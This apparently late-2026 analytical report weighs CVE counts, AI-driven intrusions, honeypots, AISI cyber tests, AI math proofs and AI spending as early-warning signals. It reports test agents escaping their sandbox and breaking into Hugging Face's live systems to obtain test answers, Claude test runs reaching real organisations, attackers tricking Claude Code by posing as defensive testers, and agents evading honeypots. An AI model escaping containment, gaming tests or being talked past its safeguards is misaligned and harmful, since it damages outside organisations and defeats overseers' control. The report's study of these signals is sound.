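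Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in CVEs to people searching code with AI. This is a judgement rather than a count, because people who report vulnerabilities don't have to credit a model. VulnCheck could tie only 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic's Glasswing programme.

Other things also push the number up:

- More organisations may now issue CVE numbers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, gives this as part of the reason for the growth. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks the counts down by reporting organisation, which helps a reader check how much of the rise comes from new issuers.
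- There is more software. The new packages and apps that agents help to write contain flaws that didn't exist a year ago.
- Searching costs less, so people find minor flaws that nobody would have paid a specialist to look for.

Software projects keep their own counts of reported and repaired flaws. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October, as Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*. A British government pilot that ran AI on government networks found hundreds of potential security issues. Unconfirmed reports inflate these counts, as do duplicate reports from people who run the same model on the same code.

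The number of newly found flaws, like the number of lines of code, is a measure close to the automated step, while the number of flaws that attackers exploit is a closer measure of harm. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at a steady 1.4% or so, but the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Google's much smaller count rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase of about two-thirds in the yearly pace. Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Both figures count flaws, not victims, so a flaw that attackers used once counts the same as one they used ten thousand times.

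### How soon attacks follow disclosure

If AI helps attackers turn a published fix into an attack, the time between disclosure and first attack should shrink. Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, show how hard this time is to measure. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The fixes came out on October 21.

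Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fix. The security company GreyNoise, which monitors its own servers for attacks, first noticed related activity about five hours before the official CVE entry appeared (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). The first successful attack on those servers came on October 28. So the interval was minus four days, minus five hours or plus almost seven days, depending on whose data is used and whether failed attempts count.

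Exploit attempts are better evidence of attackers' interest than of their ability. GreyNoise logged 209,276 attempts by October 28, and two succeeded, both from one address. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions by October 22, when German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any succeed. On the day of the first success GreyNoise logged, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. The evidence pointed to hackers linked to China, but it didn't settle whether an AI agent carried out the attacks. The PHP case is therefore poor evidence about attackers' use of AI, though it is good evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws.

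### Decoys that try to recognise agents

A honeypot is a decoy server that researchers leave open to attack so they can study the attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov tried to sort visitors into ordinary bots, AI agents and people. Their server's replies contained hidden instructions and simple questions, which an ordinary bot ignores but a language model may obey or answer. Because a person could answer too, the researchers also timed the responses and treated fast ones as a sign of a machine.

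Harmless experiments inflate such a count, because a student trying out an agent looks much like a criminal using one. A person who pastes the server's questions into a chatbot could also be mistaken for an agent. The count probably also misses a growing number of agents. An agent that reasons for several minutes before it replies may look human, and developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out.

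Agents can also learn to avoid the decoys. *Say Shibboleth* cites a test in which an attack agent identified 19% of common decoys without guidance and 97% after its prompt included clues to look for. If agents left every decoy they recognised, decoys would record 81% of unguided agents and 3% of guided ones. The number of agents could then grow 27-fold without raising the count, if they all went from unguided to guided. A falling count could therefore mean fewer agents or agents better at spotting decoys, which makes it a bad early warning of autonomous capability.

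### Three intrusions

The first well-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tricked Claude Code by presenting the work as defensive testing. The group targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

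If people take as long as before on the work they still do, an AI that does 80–90% of the work lets the same team run five to ten times as many campaigns. But people still chose the targets and built the system around Claude. The account also comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and can see only how people use Claude.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get the answers to the test. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and another internal model, and there was no human attacker. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own earlier test runs and found three in which Claude had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed.

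These cases are strong evidence of autonomy, since nobody was guiding the agents towards those targets, but weaker evidence of skill. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer, and according to Martin's September report, most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The Binance theft was far larger, but it is poor evidence of either. Thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The campaign began in June and relied on fake job interviews and malicious downloads, much like dozens of earlier North Korean attacks, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that "none of it required a model". He thought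 the only new element was the attackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' computers.

Other experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists*. Such help might leave no trace in an investigation. But Segal's argument about autonomy is more convincing, because the thieves took months and Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during the year. Anyone who treated the amount of money stolen as a sign of autonomous AI would have seen a record signal in October 2026 from an attack that people could have carried out without AI.

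### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds imitation company networks and measures how far a model gets in taking them over. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

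*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that in May a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better at The Last Ones than the earlier one, which finished it 3 times, but no model had beaten Cooling Tower before.

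AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had beaten it in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
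|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78%. The network was easier than a real one in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In September, the testing company Irregular had judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra posed a real risk but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets.

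GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest test, although it was one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A model can score zero on that test and still break into a real organisation, because the organisation may have left a password exposed.

### Claim by claim

Whether tests or incidents came first depends on the claim. The dates below are when the public could first read the evidence.

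| Claim | Test | Real-world sign | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of the work of an intrusion campaign | April 2026 | November 2025 | incident |
| An agent can break into a weakly defended network alone | April 2026 | July 2026 | test |
| AI finds enough flaws to change public counts | April 2026 | between February and August 2026 | unclear |
| An agent can take over a hardened network alone | December 2026 | none known | test |

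The espionage campaign is the best evidence that incidents can come before benchmarks. Anthropic published its account five months before any model finished one of AISI's networks. But Anthropic had already seen AI cyber ability double in six months in its own tests, so the incident was not the first sign. The campaign was also visible only to Anthropic, whose model the attackers had used, and not in any public record.

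For the second claim, the test came three months before the real-world sign. Even that comparison favours the real-world sign, because the Hugging Face intrusion began as a test. Signs of similar activity by ordinary criminals took longer to appear. On November 24 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If the rise had the same cause as the April result, the response delay was about five months and the reporting delay about two, so the sign came about seven months after the test. The attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing, and the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness.

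The third claim is a close call because both kinds of evidence appeared in the same few months. AISI reported in April that Mythos could find and exploit flaws by itself. CVE numbers come out continuously, with very little reporting delay, and January's figure was still below the forecast. Anyone tracking the monthly excess over the forecast could have had a usable signal by the summer, but would not have known its cause.

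Officials have acted on the tests without waiting for a similar attack. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the Zero Energy result.

### What a shortage of attacks implies

As late as November 3, British officials were describing a surge in fixes without a matching rise in exploitation. Seven months earlier, a model had already been able to take over AISI's small network, so it would have been wrong to conclude that agents were not much good at attacking.

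Safeguards explain part of the gap, because better ones make incidents rarer even while the underlying model improves. AISI tests models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while an attacker using the public version has to get past them. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Limits on access matter too. Anthropic at first released Mythos only to selected companies, including Amazon and JPMorgan, according to *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, so criminals did not have normal access to the one model that had passed the April test. Deterrence probably restrains governments more than criminals. A state that could get into a rival's power grid has reasons to wait, and its spies try to avoid detection.

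Suppose 600 people each want to carry out a break-in that an AI agent is capable of. If a tenth of them can get a capable model, a fifth of those get past its safeguards, a third of their victims notice, and a quarter of those victims publish evidence that an agent was responsible, the public learns of one break-in. These fractions are invented, but the example illustrates that the number of known attacks depends as much on access and disclosure as on capability. If twice as many attackers got past the safeguards, the number of known attacks would double without any improvement in the models.

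Defenders could also keep the number low by fixing flaws first. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep their structural advantage, although Chismon thinks AI will favour attackers in the short term.

A low number of attacks is stronger evidence of low capability for open models, because anyone can download their weights and remove the safeguards, and no company can close users' accounts. The NCSC says attacks became cheaper mainly because of cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. AISI found in 2025 that open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The gap had narrowed by February 2026, but AISI cautioned that it might not stay narrow after jumps as large as the one Mythos made.

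Based on the older figures, open models would match GPT-6.2 Astra's November result between May and September 2027. If break-ins at well-defended companies had not risen by spring 2028, that would be evidence that AISI's test networks are easier to break into than the companies they imitate, or that defenders had used the extra months well.

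## Papers, proofs and other scientific results

Scientists, unlike attackers, publish what they do, usually with a name and a date, so the public can read scientific records quickly. It is harder to know what a change in those records means, because the number of papers rises whenever writing gets easier. The number of famous open problems solved is much harder to inflate.

### Counting papers

Most mathematicians post their papers on the website arXiv before a journal reviews them. In 2025 it received an average of 368 papers a month in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) gives 377 for January 2026 and 743 for July. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April and 25% in August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial research contribution.

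These figures don't quite match. If a quarter of July's combinatorics papers acknowledged AI, the other 557 would still be 50% more than the monthly average for 2025. Either combinatorics relies on AI more than the rest of mathematics, or many authors use it without mentioning it.

Output per author was also rising before agents could do research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the *Science* version (2025), they dated each author's adoption of language models from the first manuscript with statistical traces of AI writing, then compared that author's submissions with those of similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Higher output could itself explain some of this link, because writing more papers gives the detector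 more chances to flag one.

Faster writing explains the 23.7% gain in output more easily than the 89.3% gain. If writing takes up a share *w* of the work on a paper and AI eliminates that work, output rises by *w* / (1 − *w*). A gain of 23.7% requires writing to have been 19% of the work, which is plausible. A gain of 89.3% requires 47%, so those researchers either used to spend nearly half their time writing or are now putting less research into each paper.

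The other main finding suggests that papers are becoming less substantial. Papers with more complex prose used to tend to be better, but the relationship reversed among manuscripts written with AI, and Kusumegi and colleagues describe an influx of papers that are "linguistically complex but substantively underwhelming". Editors who took polished writing as a quick sign of care can no longer do so. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), the team now wants to see whether language models can pick out the more rigorous articles. Until someone can do that easily, a count of papers is about as informative as a count of new apps that hardly anyone uses.

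### Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so an open problem avoids one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. If the solution is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, software can check every step, and a person only has to confirm that the theorem's statement matches the original problem. Translating a proof into Lean can take enormous effort. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep earlier result from scratch, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains.

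A problem considered open sometimes already has a solution that nobody has noticed. OpenAI researchers once announced that a GPT model had found the answer to an Erdős problem, but The Decoder reports that the model had located an existing proof in the literature.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Erdős. By September 2026 it had 1,217 entries, of which 652 were unsolved. As a rough baseline, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month, though some of those had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) estimates that people had solved around 50 with AI's help by late March 2026.

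Successes alone are weak evidence of how good a model is. According to The Decoder, a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems put the success rate at 1% to 2% in early 2026, and the successes clustered around the easier problems. A model that solves 2% of 650 problems still has 13 successes to announce. The count can also rise because people pay for more attempts, even if the models don't improve.

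### From a weak signal in August to a strong one in December

In its note, METR looked for a change in how quickly problems on older, more prestigious lists were being solved, and in mid-August it found only weak evidence of one. AI had helped solve three of the problems on these lists that year. On the best-documented list, by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems a year were solved from 2019 to 2025, and then three, one of them only partly, in less than eight months. At the old pace, a run like that would happen by chance about one time in eight. METR called the seven Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to be useful, since mathematicians had solved only one since 2000.

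Two more of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were solved within about three months. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had fallen in the six months before December 2026. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The old pace was therefore below one a year, and at that pace the chance of even four in six months is less than 0.2%. No reasonable warning level would have missed 32.

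A ranking like this should use only papers from before the wave, because solved problems attract more mentions. But even a fairly large bias from those mentions couldn't turn a rate of one a year into 32 in six months. djbinder also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can require more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

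### OpenAI's October release

A large part of the wave came on a single day. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release four days later:

- The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got somewhere on 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted.
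- The release covered 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI-made ranking puts at the top.
- 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.
- A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost somewhere between $1,700 and $17,000.

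The most famous result was an exception to the usual procedure and probably cost far more. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Each of the relevant zeros has a number called its real part, which lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that this number is always exactly ½. In 199 pages, OpenAI's model proved that it is never above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

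Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full hypothesis with Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The reporting delay was therefore about a day for the theorem's truth, but an explanation of why it is true may take years.

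### What the benchmarks showed at the time

FrontierMath is the natural comparison, because the 50 problems in its hardest tier can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI has published two of them and tests models on the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Open problems | Best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro proves a version of Erdős problem 728 | 19%, then 31% from January 23 |
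| May | an unreleased OpenAI model disproves the unit-distance conjecture | about 75% (corrected score, published in June) |
| by August 1 | an internal version of GPT-6 Astra solves ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade | at least 88% |
| October 6 | OpenAI releases results on 372 problems | 98% |
| November 20 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | 98% |

In January, FrontierMath scores were slightly ahead of real-world results. The record on the hardest tier had already risen from the 13% reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* to 19%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 40.3% on the easier tiers. Anyone following those scores would have expected models to solve minor open problems soon. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported GPT-5.2 Pro's score 19 days after the model's Erdős proof, but a gap that short only reflects when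 Epoch ran the test.

An audit found small but critical errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and scores rose across the board when Epoch corrected the errors in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The published scores were therefore too low while AI models were solving the first open problems, and gave a weaker warning than they could have.

From May onwards, results on open problems came before public benchmark scores. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI found the unit-distance disproof while evaluating an unreleased model, so that model had no public score. The August results came from Astra about a month before Epoch published any score for it. In both cases OpenAI was withholding the model, but it also decided when to make the results public.

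After that, scores on the old benchmark, such as 88% or 98%, could no longer distinguish a model that settles a few Erdős problems from one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Results on newer tests were more modest than the news suggested. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of ten new research problems basically right. Epoch's replacement benchmark, published on September 1, consists of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them and four other models solved none.

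That 3% score looked like a poor forecast five weeks later. The test was stricter in some ways than OpenAI's effort, since each model had one attempt and $300 per problem and had to write the whole proof in Lean. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. OpenAI's October model was also internal. The benchmark was still useful because it recorded both successes and failures on problems the companies hadn't chosen, while the companies published mostly successes.

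Neither real-world signs nor benchmarks gave experts much warning. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, and woke up to the news that AI had apparently proved it.

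### Factoring records and the attack on HAWK

Cryptography has similar records, because anyone can quickly check that two numbers multiply to a third or that an attack recovers a key. Much of the internet's encryption has relied on RSA, which is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3 with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on September 19 with Claude.

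The factoring records are weaker evidence of AI capability than they look. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. Six years of better chips could have supplied much of that extra computation without any AI, if someone had been willing to do the programming. The agents did that programming, which is decent evidence that they can do long engineering jobs, but not that they have new ideas about factoring.

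HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work of breaking a key from 2^128 steps to 2^64, about 18 billion billion times less. The attack required new ideas, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Because they had every reason to defend it, their withdrawal is better confirmation of the result than a benchmark score would be.

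### Records that have hardly moved

In its note, METR found no comparable acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign that its progress is speeding up. In a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI has contributed five improvements, which account for a fairly small share of total progress. This is puzzling, because a computer can score these problems as easily as it checks a proof. METR suggests several explanations, including that people spend less on these problems, that they are harder for language models, and that AI companies keep such discoveries secret.

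The delay is much longer in medicine because new drugs must go through clinical trials. Rentosertib is a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval, had received the drug on September 9. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be 2029 or 2030.

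Better models have shortened the search for proofs, but they can't shorten the time a patient's lungs take to respond to a drug. By the time regulators decide, the evidence will also be about old technology, because Insilico found the drug before its earlier trials, with tools much weaker than the agents of 2026. A rise in approvals of AI-designed drugs around 2030 would be weak evidence about autonomous capability at that time, and the absence of such a rise today is almost no evidence about agents now.

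### Who chose the problem and who checked the answer

The results differ a lot in how much help the models had. For Erdős problem 728, the mathematician Terence Tao judged that ChatGPT had worked "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. OpenAI said that most results in its October release came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders mostly have to trust its account.

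In other cases, people were closer to the work. According to OpenAI's statement about the August results, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people prepared the manuscripts together with the model. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the researcher in Anthropic's cryptography research prompted Claude with "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". A model that needs that instruction can do hard research but may settle for easy findings if left alone. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution.

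A generic prompt doesn't prove that the model succeeded without human expertise. For an earlier Anthropic result on the Riemann hypothesis, an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that such prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. In mathematics, the need for expert verification is disappearing as models learn to write their own Lean proofs, but expertise in choosing problems is harder to replace. OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from mathematicians who had already decided what was worth knowing and stated it precisely, and agents still do that part of research badly.

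Epoch AI's list of open problems shows how hard it is to assign credit. It originally marked a problem as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously. In August a team solved the inverse Galois problem for the Mathieu group M23, a long-standing question in algebra, and one member said it would be practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning sharply. Epoch credited the humans. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and it suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer. Counting them this way is reasonable for measuring what AI adds to mathematics, but it overstates autonomous capability.

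Even a fully autonomous proof is limited evidence of how well an AI can do other work. In September GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, so the two abilities don't improve at the same rate, even though computers can check the answers in both fields. The many recent proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can sustain long chains of reasoning toward a clear goal, but much weaker evidence that an agent could run a café.

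## Compute spending, AI revenue and market prices

If agents could do long, valuable work, customers would buy more of it, chips would become scarcer and investors would build more data centres. These effects would appear in different figures. Capital spending (what firms pay for buildings and equipment) reflects what investors expect to earn in later years. Revenue reflects what users already pay for. The rental price of existing chips indicates whether demand is currently outpacing supply.

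### Spending and what it assumes

The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building.

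Much of the money buys chips. Epoch AI estimates from sales data that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at once. That is an upper limit on supply, not a measure of demand.

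Anthropic's IPO filing shows how much these figures depend on expectations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Only $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

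*What Investment Data Implies* tries to infer what firms must believe to spend this much, given that they risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In its model, the planned investment fits a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The model then allows a 50% chance a year, for two years, of another boom of that size. If the two years are independent, the chance of at least one more boom is 75%. But the calculation assumes that executives invest in proportion to what they expect, and an executive could spend the same amount only because rivals are building.

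### Railways and fibre

The British railway boom of the 1840s shows how wrong investors' expectations can be. Between 1845 and 1847 Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new railway, several times the length then open. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at around 7% of national income. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their 1845 value, and companies had abandoned many of the authorised lines.

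Trains worked well, and passenger numbers roughly doubled during those five years, but investors had overestimated how much traffic each extra mile would bring. The construction boom was a correct sign that railways were a powerful technology, but it came about 15 years after Britain's first major line opened in 1830.

The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is closer to a pure false alarm. Telecoms companies laid cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by nearly 2,000 and the second by eight. Engineers also found ways to send far more data down each strand. By the early 2000s most of the fibre was unused, the price of capacity had collapsed, and several of the builders were bankrupt.

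A rise in capital spending is weak evidence that a capability exists, because investors who expect agents to work in 2028 will build capacity in 2026 whether or not agents work yet. The fibre case also suggests checking the price of existing capacity, which fell once supply had exceeded demand.

### What users already pay

Optimism can inflate capital spending more easily than revenue. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than most because they come from a stock-market filing, where companies face legal penalties for reporting false numbers.

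| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about 47% |

The first-quarter figure comes from Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and the others from Nolan.

Some of this growth came at OpenAI's expense, so the two companies' combined revenue is a better guide. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks their combined run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. It was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The total slightly understates OpenAI's contribution relative to Anthropic's, because when a customer buys through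 a cloud platform, Anthropic books the whole payment and OpenAI books only its share.

The growth of 2026 surprised the companies too. According to reporting that Epoch AI cited early in the year, both expected slower growth than their recent trends implied. You and Bye think that coding agents may have reached a critical threshold around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, much as ChatGPT turned a niche product into a popular one. If so, growth should settle down until the next threshold, which might be agents that can handle large projects or office work outside programming.

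Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed. Its run rate reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. If July's revenue was a twelfth of that, August and September averaged about $5.8 billion each, a run rate of only $70 billion. Run rates are rough, but the filing's quarterly figures also show a slowdown. Price cuts and discounts explain little of it. They reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

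A shortage of chips may explain more. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it attributed mainly to computing bought under short-term deals. It said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. A company that pays a premium for extra chips probably has customers it could not otherwise serve. Revenue can therefore level off while capability is still rising.

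High revenue also doesn't show that agents work without supervision, because people pay for assistants that they watch closely too. Epoch AI found in May that Anthropic had revenue of about $14 million per employee, more than any other technology company it compared, and suggested that productivity gains from AI could be part of the reason. But measuring productivity this way requires first subtracting Anthropic's largest supplier bill, which is for computing and infrastructure. That bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against revenue of $17 billion, so the adjusted figure would be less than half as large.

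### Why a rising rent on an old chip matters

Nvidia launched the H100, a chip for training and running AI models, in 2022. Its rental price should fall every year, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. According to Wiblin, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. But the rental price of an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and early July 2026. If it had fallen at the usual rate, it would have dropped by about 19% in those seven months, so it was about 85% higher than expected.

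Supply was also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, a pace at which it nearly doubles in seven months. If a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity people want by 1%, demand at the old price must have grown almost threefold for the price to rise by half while the quantity nearly doubled.

Chip rents are also useful because no single AI company controls them. A company that kept a strong model to itself would still have to find chips to run it at scale, which would raise rents for everyone.

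The most useful GPU rental prices are for contracts of about a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers set on-demand prices and rarely change them, while contracts of four or five years mostly go to AI laboratories. Smaller customers compete with overflow demand from large buyers in the one-year market, so shortages appear there first. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month, and its index rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. The firm also arranges some of these rentals and sells data to investors, so it benefits from interest in the market.

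Several other things can push the rent up:

- Memory prices. Contract prices for some types of memory were heading for four or five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which kept chips off the market.
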